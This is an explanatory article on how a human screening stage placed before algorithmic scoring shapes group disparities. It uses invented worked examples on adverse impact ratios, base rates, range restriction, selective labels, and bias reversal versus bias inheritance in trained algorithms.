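# Human screening before algorithmic scoring: how the first filter shapes the pool and group disparities

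## What human-first screening is and the terms needed to study it

Human-first screening is a selection process in which a person decides who goes forward and an algorithm then scores only the people who remain. For example, a recruiter at a large company might read 2,000 applications for a job and pass 500 on. A scoring tool then ranks those 500, perhaps using a test, a recorded interview or the text of the CV, and the company invites the people at the top. The tool never scores the other 1,500, so the recruiter's decision determines which members of each group can be ranked. The research question is how much of the final gap between groups comes from that first decision, and whether the algorithm then widens or narrows it.

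Human screening is often quick. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) describes how human resources officers at a European company in the Fortune Global 500 narrow the list of applicants for each opening to a pool of suitable candidates. The officers aimed to spend one minute per candidate, or about 33 hours for 2,000 applications. They looked mainly for people who met minimum requirements and sometimes searched only part of the list, so an applicant could be dropped without anyone having read the application. The study covers only the human stage, not algorithmic scoring.

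Outside hiring, too, people screen cases before an algorithm scores them. In child welfare, a teacher or neighbour reports a family and a tool scores the report. Call screeners in Allegheny County in the US have since 2016 used a score for the likelihood of harm to the child within two years (Allegheny County, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). In criminal justice, police arrest someone and a tool scores the defendant. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) limits its nine-factor pretrial score to people arrested in the community whose cases are still pending. In lending, a loan officer encourages one customer to apply and discourages another, and a credit model scores only the applications that arrive.

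Passing the first filter is an opportunity in hiring and lending, but a burden for a family under investigation or a person under arrest. In those last two cases, a group that passes more often is worse off.

### The terms in one worked example

Suppose the 2,000 applications come from two groups of 1,000 each, A and B, with A as the reference group. All the numbers here are invented. The *applicant pool* is everyone who applies, here 2,000 people. The *screened pool* is everyone the recruiter lets through, here 500. A group's *pass rate* at a stage is the share of its members entering that stage who get through. The *adverse impact ratio* is one group's pass rate divided by the reference group's.

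| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Pass the recruiter | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Get an invitation after scoring | 60 (20% of 300) | 30 (15% of 200) | 0.75 |
| Invitations as a share of all applicants | 6% | 3% | 0.50 |

The 0.67 and the 0.75 are *stage* ratios, each covering one step. Their product, 0.50, is the *cumulative* ratio, which covers every step so far. A later stage *amplifies* a disparity if it moves the cumulative ratio away from 1, as the tool does here by lowering it from 0.67 to 0.50, and *dampens* the disparity if it moves the ratio towards 1. If the company had invited 50 people from A and 40 from B, the tool's stage ratio would have been 1.2, and the cumulative ratio would have risen to 0.80. If it had invited 54 and 36, which is 18% of each group's survivors, the tool's stage ratio would have been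 1, meaning no disparity at that stage, and the cumulative ratio would have stayed at 0.67.

Computing a cumulative ratio requires a record of who was in the applicant pool, and organisations do not always keep one. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, describes an analyst who chooses search keywords before a platform filters the job seekers. This resembles human-first screening, although the analyst shapes the filter rather than picking people one by one. The agency keeps no record of the make-up of the group the search leaves out.

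Pass rates include both qualified and unqualified people. The *base rate* is the share of a group in a given pool who are qualified. If the tool predicts something else, such as a missed court date, the base rate is the share who have that outcome. Suppose 400 people in each group could do the job well, a base rate of 40% in the applicant pool. If the recruiter's choices include 210 qualified people from A and 160 from B, the base rates in the screened pool are 70% and 80%. Group B now looks stronger, although the recruiter turned away 240 of its qualified members and only 190 of A's.

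*Equal opportunity* is the fairness criterion that qualified people of each group are selected at the same rate. Whether a process meets it depends on the pool used to calculate the rates. In the version with 54 and 36 invitations, if 42 and 32 of them go to qualified people, the tool selects 20% of the qualified members of each group in the screened pool and meets the criterion exactly. In the applicant pool, the rates are 10.5% and 8%, so the process as a whole fails. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, always specify in their definition the population over which the criterion must hold. They study a rule that developers adjust for fairness on already screened people and then apply to a wider population. The order of events is different here, but the pool must still be specified.

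The *standardized difference* (*d*) is the gap between two groups' mean scores in standard deviations. Means of 70 and 65 with a standard deviation of 10 give *d* = 0.5. *Range restriction* is the reduced spread of scores, and the weaker correlations, among people who have already been selected. It can change *d* even when the gap in points stays the same, because a five-point gap with a standard deviation of 5 gives *d* = 1.0. It also makes a test appear less predictive. If selection on the score halves its standard deviation, a correlation of 0.50 between score and later performance falls to about 0.28, under the usual assumptions of a linear relation with even scatter around it.

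### Whom the algorithm scores and what it learned from

A human filter can affect an algorithm in two ways that are easy to confuse. It decides which people the algorithm scores, and it may also have decided whose records the developers used to train the algorithm. The scoring effect occurs in every human-first process, even if the company bought a tool that a vendor built years earlier on data from elsewhere. The training effect depends on where the training data came from.

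The training effect can occur even when no human screens the current applicants first. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that pymetrics, a vendor whose hiring tests are online games, trains a separate model for each client. It uses the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success and random profiles from its database as the contrast. Every new applicant plays the games before the employer decides whom to interview, so no human screens applicants before the model scores them. But people at the company hired the employees whose gameplay trained the model, so their past choices still affect the scores. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* makes the general point that employers' past hiring decisions often determine who is in the dataset.

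If the company in the example hires 20 people, it learns how those 20 perform but not how the other 1,980 would have done. Its training data then have what researchers call *selective labels*, meaning that the outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, give the standard cases: a court cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date, and a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds school admissions and healthcare.

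The missing outcomes would matter less if the human had decided on recorded facts alone, since an analyst could then compare cases with the same recorded facts. But the human usually also used information that the algorithm's data do not contain, such as how a candidate sounded on the phone. Such pieces of information are called *unobservables*. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats them as a complication in addition to selective labels when researchers ask whether an algorithm would do better than, say, a judge.

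An algorithm trained on such data can reproduce the human's bias or reverse it, depending on how developers use the data. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) use the term *bias reversal* for the result that more human bias against a group can make an algorithm trained on those who passed the screen more favourable to that group. In hiring, this happens because group members who cleared a higher bar tend to be strong in ways the data do not record, and the algorithm's predictions extend that strength to the whole group. In *bias inheritance*, the algorithm instead reproduces the human's bias. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) associates reversal with an algorithm that learns from accepted applicants and predicts who is qualified, and inheritance with one that learns from all applicants and predicts whom the human would accept.

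Neither result carries over directly to human-first screening, because in Rambachan and Roth's model the algorithm replaces the human and applies its rule to the whole population. In a human-first process, the human stays and the algorithm scores only people who have passed the human's screen, perhaps by much the same standard that the people in its training data met.

### Three ways a screener can be biased

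The recruiter in the example passes 30% of one group and 20% of the other, and several different ways of thinking could produce this difference. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) surveys the economic theories.

*Taste-based discrimination* means treating equally productive people differently because of a preference about their group. The theory goes back to the economist Gary Becker in 1957. In a screening model, the recruiter applies a higher threshold to one group. For example, the recruiter might pass members of A whose chance of doing well seems to be at least 50%, but require at least 60% for members of B.

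*Statistical discrimination* means judging people partly by beliefs about their group. The bar is the same for everyone, but the estimate is not. In the version that Edmund Phelps published in 1972, the employer receives an imperfect signal of each person's productivity and blends it with the group's average:

estimate = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × group average

The weight *w* is the variance of true productivity divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the signal, so a noisier signal gets less weight. Suppose *w* is one half and the recruiter believes that average productivity is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. If a candidate from each group has a signal of 70, the recruiter estimates their productivity at 65 and 60, and only the candidate from A passes a cutoff of 62. In Phelps's model, the employer's belief about the averages is correct, while Onuchic also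 covers newer models in which evaluators hold inaccurate beliefs or think in stereotypes.

*Less accurate judgement of one group* can occur without dislike of the group or a belief that it is weaker. A recruiter may find it harder to read CVs from unfamiliar schools or countries. Economists usually class this as statistical discrimination because it follows from the same formula, but it works differently enough to deserve its own name. Suppose both groups average 60, and *w*, the weight on the recruiter's impression, is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. An impression of 80 becomes an estimate of 76 for a member of A and 68 for a member of B, while an impression of 40 becomes 44 and 52. The lower weight therefore hurts strong candidates from B and helps weak ones.

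In Phelps's model these gains and losses cancel out, because the employer pays each person exactly the estimate and the two groups earn the same on average. Onuchic explains that they no longer cancel out once pay stops being a straight-line function of the estimate. A pass-or-fail decision is far from a straight-line function. If the estimate must reach 70 to pass, a member of A needs an impression of 72.5 and a member of B needs 85, so fewer people from B pass even though the groups are equally able.

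All of this assumes that the recruiter knows their impressions of B are noisy and discounts them accordingly. If the recruiter instead takes every impression at face value, the noise spreads out the impressions of B, so more of them land above a high bar and more of the people who pass do so by luck.

Any of these can cause an unequal pass rate, but each leaves a different pool of people for an algorithm to score or learn from. Compared with an equal and accurate standard, a higher bar for B makes the survivors stronger on average, while unnoticed noise makes them weaker. Rambachan and Roth assume throughout that the human's bias is taste-based, and they caution that stereotypes or unequal noise may lead to other conclusions.

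### The reverse order

Most published work on hiring algorithms studies the opposite sequence, in which the algorithm goes first and a human second. Brookings treats this as the standard case, with software culling and ranking the résumés and a person making the final choice. Employers use this order largely because of the volume of applications. In the pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, the average position drew 2,404 applications. The algorithm recommended 58.2% of applicants per position on average, and employers typically rejected the rest. Across all positions, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a stage ratio of 0.90. Because no screening came before the algorithm, this is also the cumulative ratio up to that point, whereas in a human-first process the two could differ.

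Other studies also examine hiring in which an algorithm acts first. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) looks at distortions that arise when an employer uses an AI evaluator for the earliest stage of hiring. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters who search for candidates themselves, AI recommendations alone, and recruiters acting on AI recommendations. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, the candidates recruiters chose from them scored 0.791, and manual search scored 0.813. A human who screens after an algorithm can apparently reduce a disparity the algorithm produced, but this is not evidence about what happens when the algorithm screens second.

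Some findings from these studies carry over to human-first screening. Stage ratios multiply in either order, and any early stage puts a ceiling on the later ones. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) illustrates this ceiling with a perfect ranking step that still cannot recover a qualified candidate whom an earlier step left out. In the worked example, the ceiling for group B is 160 of its 400 qualified applicants, however good the scoring tool is. Findings about training on past human decisions also apply, as long as the data arose in a similar way.

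Measurements of an algorithm's disparities are harder to apply to human-first screening. A ratio such as 0.90 describes the tool's results when it scores everyone who applied. If a recruiter screens applicants first, the pool the tool scores changes, by amounts that may differ between groups, so the old ratio is at best a rough guess at the new one. A recruiter who screens second can also use private knowledge to overrule a score that looks wrong, whereas one who screens first has already used that knowledge, and the algorithm then ranks the remaining applicants without it.

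## How a human filter changes base rates and scores

A human filter can change how often an algorithm passes members of each group, even if the algorithm never changes. Suppose an employer uses a fixed scoring tool that isn't trained on its recruiters' decisions. The recruiters still determine the mix of qualified and unqualified people the tool scores, and the tool's pass rate depends on that mix.

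### One tool and two recruiters

In another invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 400 in each group are qualified. The recruiter passes 80% of A's qualified applicants and 30% of its unqualified ones, so 500 people from A reach the tool and 64% of them are qualified. The tool passes 90% of the qualified people it scores and 20% of the unqualified, regardless of group. It selects 324 members of A, of whom 288 are qualified and 36 are not. If it had scored everyone who applied, it would have selected 480 people from each group, with no disparity.

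Two recruiters could both treat A this way but treat B differently. One holds B to a stricter standard and passes 60% of its qualified applicants and 10% of the rest. The other judges B less accurately and passes 50% of its qualified applicants and 40% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B, stricter bar | Group B, less accurate judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who pass the recruiter | 320 of 400 | 240 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
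| Unqualified people who pass the recruiter | 180 of 600 | 60 of 600 | 240 of 600 |
| Screened pool | 500 | 300 | 440 |
| Base rate in the screened pool | 64% | 80% | 45% |
| People the tool selects | 324 | 228 | 228 |
| Qualified people among them | 288 | 216 | 180 |
| Tool's pass rate | 64.8% | 76.0% | 51.8% |
| Recruiter's stage ratio | | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Tool's stage ratio | | 1.17 | just under 0.80 |
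| Cumulative ratio | | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both recruiters leave B with 228 selected people and a cumulative ratio of 0.70, but the ratios at each stage are very different. With the stricter bar, the recruiter seems to cause the whole disparity and the tool seems to favour B. With the less accurate judgement, the recruiter looks nearly even-handed and the tool looks like the main source of the disparity, since its ratio falls just below the 0.80 that US regulators treat as a warning level. The tool has the same error rates in both cases, yet it reduces the disparity left by the first recruiter and increases the disparity left by the second.

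### When the tool amplifies and when it dampens

The tool's pass rate for any group in this example is 20% plus 0.7 times the group's base rate in the screened pool. Whichever group has the higher base rate among the survivors therefore has the higher pass rate. The recruiter changes the base rate as follows:

odds of being qualified in the screened pool = odds in the applicant pool × (share of qualified people who pass ÷ share of unqualified people who pass)

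Medical statisticians call the fraction in brackets the positive likelihood ratio. It measures how well a decision separates the two kinds of people. The recruiter's ratio for A is 80/30, or 2.67. For B it is 6 with the stricter bar and 1.25 with the less accurate judgement. If the groups start with equal base rates and the tool has the same error rates for both, the tool's stage ratio is above 1 when the recruiter's likelihood ratio is higher for B than for A, and below 1 when it is lower. The total number of B members the recruiter passes does not affect whether the stage ratio is above or below 1.

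The tool moves the ratio in opposite directions in the two cases because it changes the mix of qualified and unqualified people. The recruiter's overall ratio is an average of the ratios among qualified and unqualified applicants, weighted by each group's share of A's survivors, 64% and 36%. With the stricter bar, the two ratios are 0.75 and 0.33, and the average is 0.60. The tool then removes most of the unqualified people, which changes the weights to 89% and 11% and moves the cumulative ratio towards the ratio among the qualified. The cumulative ratio therefore rises from 0.60 towards 0.75 with the stricter bar, and falls from 0.88 towards 0.625 with the less accurate judgement. Both end at 0.70, which is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.

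A more accurate tool is therefore not always better for B. If the tool passed 10% of unqualified people instead of 20%, the cumulative ratio would rise to 0.73 with the stricter bar and fall to 0.67 with the less accurate judgement. With a perfect tool, the ratios would be 0.75 and 0.625.

Inaccurate judgement can even make the first stage look favourable to B. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models a decision maker who sees each candidate's true quality plus noise, with more noise for one group, and picks the highest estimates. The noisier group has the higher pass rate if there are places for fewer than half the candidates, and the lower one if there are places for more than half. Suppose the recruiter in the example passes 60% of B's qualified applicants and 45% of the unqualified. Then 510 members of B get through, a pass-rate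 ratio of 1.02. The tool selects 270 of them, so its own ratio is 0.82 and the cumulative ratio is 0.83. An observer who looked only at pass rates would blame the tool for the entire gap, although the recruiter rejected 40% of B's qualified applicants and only 20% of A's.

The tool can also amplify a disparity when nobody has judged B unfairly. Suppose 300 of B's 1,000 applicants are qualified and the recruiter passes them at the same rates as A's applicants, 80% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified. Then 450 pass and the tool selects 258 of them. The recruiter's ratio is 0.90 and the cumulative ratio is 0.80, even though qualified members of both groups have the same chance of being selected.

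### The gap among qualified applicants

Among the 400 qualified people in each group, the process selects 72% in A, 54% in B with the stricter bar and 45% in B with the less accurate judgement. The ratios of B's rate to A's are 0.75 and 0.625, the same as after the recruiter's screening, because the tool passes 90% of the qualified survivors in both groups. This equal pass rate meets the equal opportunity criterion in the screened pool, but it also means that the tool does not correct the gap in the applicant pool. With the stricter bar, the tool makes the groups' overall selection rates more alike because A has more unqualified survivors for it to reject, but it does not bring back any of the 160 qualified members of B whom the recruiter turned away.

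Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) prove in *Fair Pipelines* that these ratios multiply from stage to stage, whether people or machines make the decisions. In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. If the employer interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate and then hires from both groups at the same rate, the expected hires are 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority applicants. The expected numbers are the same if the employer interviews both groups at the same rate and then hires minority interviewees at three times the majority's rate.

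In principle, a later stage can compensate for an earlier one, but it may not be able to do so fully. To close the gap in the worked example, the tool would have to pass B's qualified survivors 1.33 times as often as A's after the stricter bar, and 1.6 times as often after the less accurate judgement. It already passes 90% of A's, so it would need to pass more than 100% of B's. Even if it passed every qualified survivor from B, the ratios among qualified applicants would reach only 0.83 and 0.69. The employer could close the rest of the gap only by selecting fewer qualified people from A. Bower and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the first stage interviews just one or two members of a minority, so the second can at most hire those few.

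The proof also requires "qualified" to have the same definition at both stages. A recruiter may look for a well-written CV while the tool predicts performance in the job. Some people would do the job well but never had help writing a CV. If they are more common in group B, a recruiter who is fair to everyone with a good CV still passes too few of the people in B who would do the job well.

### What happens to the scores

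Most tools produce a score, and the employer decides where to draw the line. Suppose that within each group the recruiter's impressions and the tool's scores both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is *r*. The recruiter passes everyone whose impression is at least *c* standard deviations above the average for their own group. The survivors' mean tool score is then higher than their group's original mean by

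*r* × λ(*c*), where λ(*c*) = φ(*c*) / (1 − Φ(*c*))

Here φ(*c*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *c*, and 1 − Φ(*c*) is the area to the right of *c*, which is the share of the group that passes. The quantity λ(*c*) is how far the survivors' average impression lies above their group's average. The spread of the tool's scores shrinks from 1 to

√(1 − *r*² λ(*c*) [λ(*c*) − *c*])

Both formulas come from splitting the tool's score into two parts. One part is *r* times the recruiter's impression, and the other is unrelated to it and has variance 1 − *r*². The cut changes only the first part. *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination* (Linden, 2026) uses the same split for medical studies that enrol only patients whose first reading, of blood pressure for example, is above some cutoff. The second reading corresponds to the tool's score. In Linden's simulations, ignoring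 the cutoff led to overestimating the variance of the change between readings by up to 40%, even when both readings were equally variable before the cutoff was applied.

Let *r* be 0.5, and let B's applicants average 0.2 below A's on the tool. The recruiter's cutoff is 0 for A, which passes half the group, and 1 for B, which passes 16%. λ is 0.80 for A and 1.53 for B, so the mean scores rise by 0.40 and 0.76. B's deficit of 0.2 becomes a lead of about 0.16. The standard deviations shrink to 0.92 and 0.89, so the standardized difference is about 0.18 in B's favour.

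The lead helps B only a little. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the recruiter passes 500 from A and 159 from B. If the tool then passes everyone who scores above the average for A's applicants, it selects 333 from A and 117 from B. The tool's stage ratio is 1.10, compared with 0.84 if it had scored every applicant. But the cumulative ratio rises only from 0.32 after the recruiter to 0.35 after the tool.

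The first cut's effect on the second stage depends on *r*. If the tool's scores were uncorrelated with the recruiter's impressions, the survivors from B would still be 0.2 behind, and they move ahead only when *r* exceeds about 0.28. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) models the reverse order, in which an algorithm screens first and a manager second. The algorithm shortlists equal numbers of men and women from a pool with fewer women, which requires a lower cutoff for women. If the algorithm's and manager's scores are uncorrelated, half of the people hired are women. The share of women falls as the correlation rises, and with perfect correlation the balanced shortlist makes no difference to who is hired.

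The same arithmetic applies when a test comes first. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006), in *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection*, used typical correlations and group differences from earlier research on hiring tests, with no algorithm involved. In their figures, Black applicants average 1.00 standard deviation below white applicants on a cognitive test and 0.23 below on a structured interview. If the cognitive test comes first and about 45% of applicants pass it, the interview gap among those who remain falls to 0.06. If the interview comes first, the gap on the cognitive test barely changes, from 1.00 to 0.96. A filter can also widen a later difference, as it did in their three-stage example for a group that initially scored higher on the second test.

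### Why the screened pool cannot reveal bias

In these formulas, *c* is the distance between the recruiter's cut and the group's average impression. For B, *c* is 1 if the recruiter demands one standard deviation more from B than from A, or if both groups face the same cut and B's impressions average one standard deviation lower. De Corte and colleagues' general method has the same property, because each group's results depend only on the common cut minus that group's average difference. If B's applicants have the same distribution of tool scores and the same correlation *r* in both situations, then 16% pass in both, and their tool scores have the same mean, spread and shape.

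The recruiter's impressions of B's applicants could be lower because the applicants are weaker on whatever the recruiter is trying to judge, or because the recruiter marks them down without noticing. The survivors' tool scores don't distinguish between these explanations either.

The example with qualified and unqualified people has the same problem. With the stricter bar, 300 members of B reached the tool, and 240 of them were qualified. A recruiter who passes 80% of qualified and 30% of unqualified people in both groups would produce the same pool if B had 500 applicants, 300 of them qualified. The tool would again select 228, but qualified members of B would have faced no worse odds than qualified members of A. To tell the two situations apart, an analyst needs information about the people the recruiter rejected, starting with how many there were.

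### When recruiter and tool make the same mistakes

The calculations with qualified and unqualified people have so far assumed that, among equally qualified people, the recruiter's and the tool's decisions are independent. This is often unrealistic, since both may read the same CV. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the usual correction for two medical tests, adding a covariance term to the product of their pass rates. For qualified people in A, the share who pass both stages becomes 0.8 × 0.9 plus the covariance.

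Suppose that in both groups the recruiter's and the tool's decisions have a correlation of 0.3 among qualified people and 0.3 among unqualified people. If the tool scored everyone, it would still pass 90% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified, but among A's survivors it passes 94.5% and 38%. The cumulative ratio rises slightly, from 0.70 to 0.72 with the stricter bar and 0.76 with the less accurate judgement. The ratios among qualified applicants also rise, to 0.77 and 0.65. B gains because its recruiter has already rejected many of the people the tool would have rejected. But the tool also becomes a weaker check on the recruiter, selecting 69 unqualified people from A instead of 36 and, after the less accurate judgement, 83 from B instead of 48.

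The effect reverses if the recruiter and the tool tend to make the same errors only about A, perhaps because both react to the same well-known schools and employers on A's CVs. The cumulative ratio then falls to 0.61 after either recruiter. Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove a similar result for their algorithm-first model, in which women's share of hires falls if the two sets of scores agree less closely for women than for men.

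Shared errors can be large in practice. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports on patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second time. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. A recruiter and a scoring tool presumably have less in common than two rounds of one test. The nearest evidence from hiring concerns pairs of algorithms, not a human and an algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues found that among people who applied to ten positions using the same vendor's algorithms, 4% got a reject recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce.

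Errors can also look shared when the recruiter and the tool make unrelated mistakes, because being qualified is usually a matter of degree. Someone who just misses the standard is much more likely to get past either of them than someone far below it. The unqualified people who survive the recruiter are therefore mostly near misses, and the tool will pass more of them than the 20% that its developers measured on a general population. Qualified survivors tend to be clearly qualified, so the tool passes more of them too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes this pattern in medicine, where a test used on patients already suspected of having a disease catches more of the true cases and raises more false alarms among the healthy than it would in the general population. The paper cites a review that found accuracy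 varied significantly with how common the disease was in about a third of 23 meta-analyses.

A stricter filter changes the error rates more. If the human filter is stricter for one group, a tool with identical error rates for A and B among all applicants can have different error rates for the two groups among those who pass. The assumption behind the exact ratios of 0.75 and 0.625 would then no longer hold.

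### A fixed number of places

In the main example, the tool selects everyone who meets its standard, so the recruiter's treatment of B does not affect A. But employers usually have a limited number of places. Suppose there are 552, and the employer draws at random from the people the tool recommends. If the recruiter had treated B like A, the tool would have recommended 324 people from each group, and each group would have received 276 places. With either of the two recruiters, A gets 324 places and B gets 228, so 48 places move from B to A.

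If the employer instead fills places from the top of the ranking, the number of places also determines the threshold, and therefore the tool's stage ratio. In the example with normal scores, 450 places put the threshold at the average for A's applicants, which gave a stage ratio of 1.10. With 177 places, the threshold is one standard deviation higher, the stage ratio is 1.22, and the cumulative ratio is 0.39 instead of 0.35. Disparities therefore change with the number of vacancies, even if the recruiter and the tool stay the same.

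Emelianov and colleagues show that the number of places matters for quality too. In their two-stage model, a noisy first judgement produces a shortlist, and the decision maker then observes the true quality of everyone on it and fills a fixed number of places. Requiring equal pass rates across groups at the first stage raises the quality of the people finally selected if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of places, or if it includes most of the applicants. For shortlists between these lengths, the requirement can lower quality somewhat, but by much less than it raises quality in the other cases.

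If the employer instead takes a fixed number from each group, say 200 from A and 200 from B, again at random from the tool's recommendations, the cumulative ratio is 1 whatever the recruiter did. But the number of qualified people among the 200 from B still depends on the recruiter. It is 189 after the stricter bar and 158 after the less accurate judgement, compared with 178 among the 200 from A.

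### Thresholds and calibration from another pool

Many tools report a probability, and a tool is calibrated if, for example, 50% of the people with a score of 50% turn out to be qualified. A vendor may well have checked calibration on a pool that no human had screened. In that case the scores are too low for survivors, because passing the recruiter is itself evidence of being qualified. If the recruiter and the tool make independent errors, multiplying the odds by the recruiter's likelihood ratio corrects the score. In the worked example, a survivor from A with a score of 50% has a 73% chance of being qualified. For a survivor from B with the same score, the chance is 86% after the stricter bar and 56% after the less accurate judgement. A single threshold on the uncorrected score is therefore too hard on B relative to A after the stricter bar, and too easy after the less accurate judgement.

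Such a mistake can be large. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know what a positive result on a new test for bacterial infection means, in a practice where 10% of the patients concerned have one. The doctor would put the chance of infection at 78% using accuracy figures from a study of hospital patients known to be infected and a comparison group from another clinic, but at 50% using figures from the general population.

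An employer could try to fix the problem by also giving the tool the recruiter's rating. Mendoza, Bard and colleagues (2004), in *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs*, show why this can work. When only applicants who pass one test take a second, the relation between the second test and later job performance is distorted. A regression that includes both tests avoids this distortion, at least under the usual assumptions that scores are normally distributed and selection depends only on recorded results. A recruiter's decision often violates the second assumption because it also reflects information that wasn't recorded.

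Recalibrating the tool on the screened pool avoids the vendor's mistake but can introduce another. Kallus and Zhou simulated a lender who used only past borrowers to set a separate threshold for each group, so that creditworthy people in both groups would be equally likely to get a loan. When the lender applied these thresholds to all applicants, the one for the disadvantaged group was too high at every setting they tried. In a human-first process the tool does score only screened people, so thresholds tuned on that pool work as intended within it, but they don't account for the people who never reached it. In the example with normal scores, B's survivors lead by 0.16, so an employer who wants equal pass rates among survivors has to set a higher threshold for B. The tool's stage ratio becomes 1, and the cumulative ratio falls from 0.35 back to the recruiter's 0.32.

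## When the human filter also supplies the training data

The scoring tool discussed so far came from outside the company, so the recruiter changed whom it scored but not how it scored them. If the company trains the tool on its own records, the recruiter affects the scores too, because those records contain outcomes only for people who passed an earlier human screen. Rambachan and Roth showed that the direction of this effect depends mainly on what the developers train the algorithm to predict.

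*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea of selective labels in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, but medical statisticians already knew of a closely related problem, verification bias, in 1983. A hospital learns who has a disease only among the patients whom doctors send for a definitive test, so a study of those patients can give a wrong estimate of another test's accuracy.

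### Why a higher bar raises predictions

In the hiring version of Rambachan and Roth's model, every applicant has recorded facts, such as education and experience, and unrecorded traits, such as how they come across in conversation. A manager sees both and combines them into an accurate estimate of productivity. The manager accepts applicants from group A if their estimate is at least *c*, and applicants from group B if it is at least *c* + τ, where τ measures the bias against B. The company then records productivity only for the people accepted. A data scientist uses these records to predict productivity from the recorded facts and group membership.

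The proof takes a few lines. Consider all the members of B who share the same recorded facts, and let μ be their average productivity. For each of them, let *u* be the manager's estimate minus μ. This difference reflects what the manager noticed and the database lacks, and it averages zero across these applicants. The manager accepts someone if μ + *u* is at least *c* + τ, so the average productivity of the people accepted, which is also what the algorithm learns to predict, is

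prediction for B = μ + average of *u* among people whose *u* is at least *c* + τ − μ

If τ rises, the manager drops the accepted people with the lowest *u*, so the average *u* of those who remain can't fall. Since μ doesn't depend on τ, the prediction for B rises or stays the same. Predictions for A don't change, because A's cutoff doesn't depend on τ. This is bias reversal, in which more bias against B can make the algorithm more favourable to B.

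The argument depends on the manager using unobservables. If the manager used only recorded facts, *u* would be zero for everyone, and the algorithm would predict μ no matter how biased the manager was.

Rambachan and Roth's main example is police searches, where passing the filter means being searched and is therefore a burden. A biased officer searches African Americans on weaker suspicion than whites, so a smaller share of the African Americans searched are carrying anything illegal. An algorithm trained on the searches predicts a lower risk for African Americans than it would if the officer had been fair.

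### Three things to predict

The algorithm instead inherits the manager's bias if the developers choose either of two other targets. They might train it to predict the manager's decision, which Rambachan and Roth describe as common in hiring. Or they might keep the true outcome but enter a zero for everyone the manager rejected, as some medical applications do for patients who were never tested.

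Suppose productivity follows a standard normal distribution in both groups, the manager observes it perfectly, and all applicants have the same recorded facts. The algorithm can then distinguish applicants only by group. The manager requires productivity above 0 from applicants in A and above 1 from applicants in B, so half of A and 16% of B pass.

| What the algorithm predicts | Records used | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Result |
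|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | People who passed | 0.80 | 1.53 | Bias reversal |
| The manager's decision | All applicants | 0.50 | 0.16 | Bias inheritance |
| Productivity, with zero for the rejected | All applicants | 0.40 | 0.24 | Bias inheritance |

The first row shows the survivors' average productivity, which is λ in the earlier example with normal scores. The second row shows the pass rates, and the third is the product of the first two.

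The manager's bias affects the first calculation only by changing who is in the data. In the other two, everyone is in the data, but the bias changes how they are recorded. When B's bar rises from 0 to 1, the 34% of the group with productivity between 0 and 1 are recorded as rejections instead of acceptances in the second calculation, and as zeros instead of their actual productivity in the third. Rambachan and Roth use a yes-or-no outcome, so a zero means failure. In this example zero is the average productivity, which makes the third method less harsh than usual.

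Bias reversal happens because the algorithm overestimates B's applicants more than A's. The true average is 0 in both groups, but the algorithm trained on survivors overestimates A's applicants by 0.80 and B's by 1.53. As the manager becomes more biased, the algorithm becomes more favourable to B's applicants and less accurate about them.

### If the manager stays in place

In Rambachan and Roth's model, the algorithm replaces the manager. The deduction below applies their model to a human-first process, in which the manager continues to screen.

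The members of B who reach the algorithm have cleared a bar of 1, and their average productivity is 1.53. The prediction was far too high for B's applicants in general, but it is exactly right for those the algorithm scores. With 1,000 applicants per group, 500 people from A and 159 from B reach the algorithm. If there are 400 places, an algorithm trained on people who passed the human filter gives 159 to B and 241 to A, and the cumulative ratio rises from 0.32 to 0.66. No algorithm filling 400 places could raise the ratio further, because nobody from B is left to select.

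An algorithm trained on the manager's decisions would instead give all 400 places to A, even though B's survivors are better by 0.73 on average. The manager's bias would count against B twice, at the first stage and again in the scores. Filling in zeros would produce the same ranking. Bias inheritance is therefore more damaging in a human-first process than in the model's usual setting, because the people it penalises have already met the higher standard.

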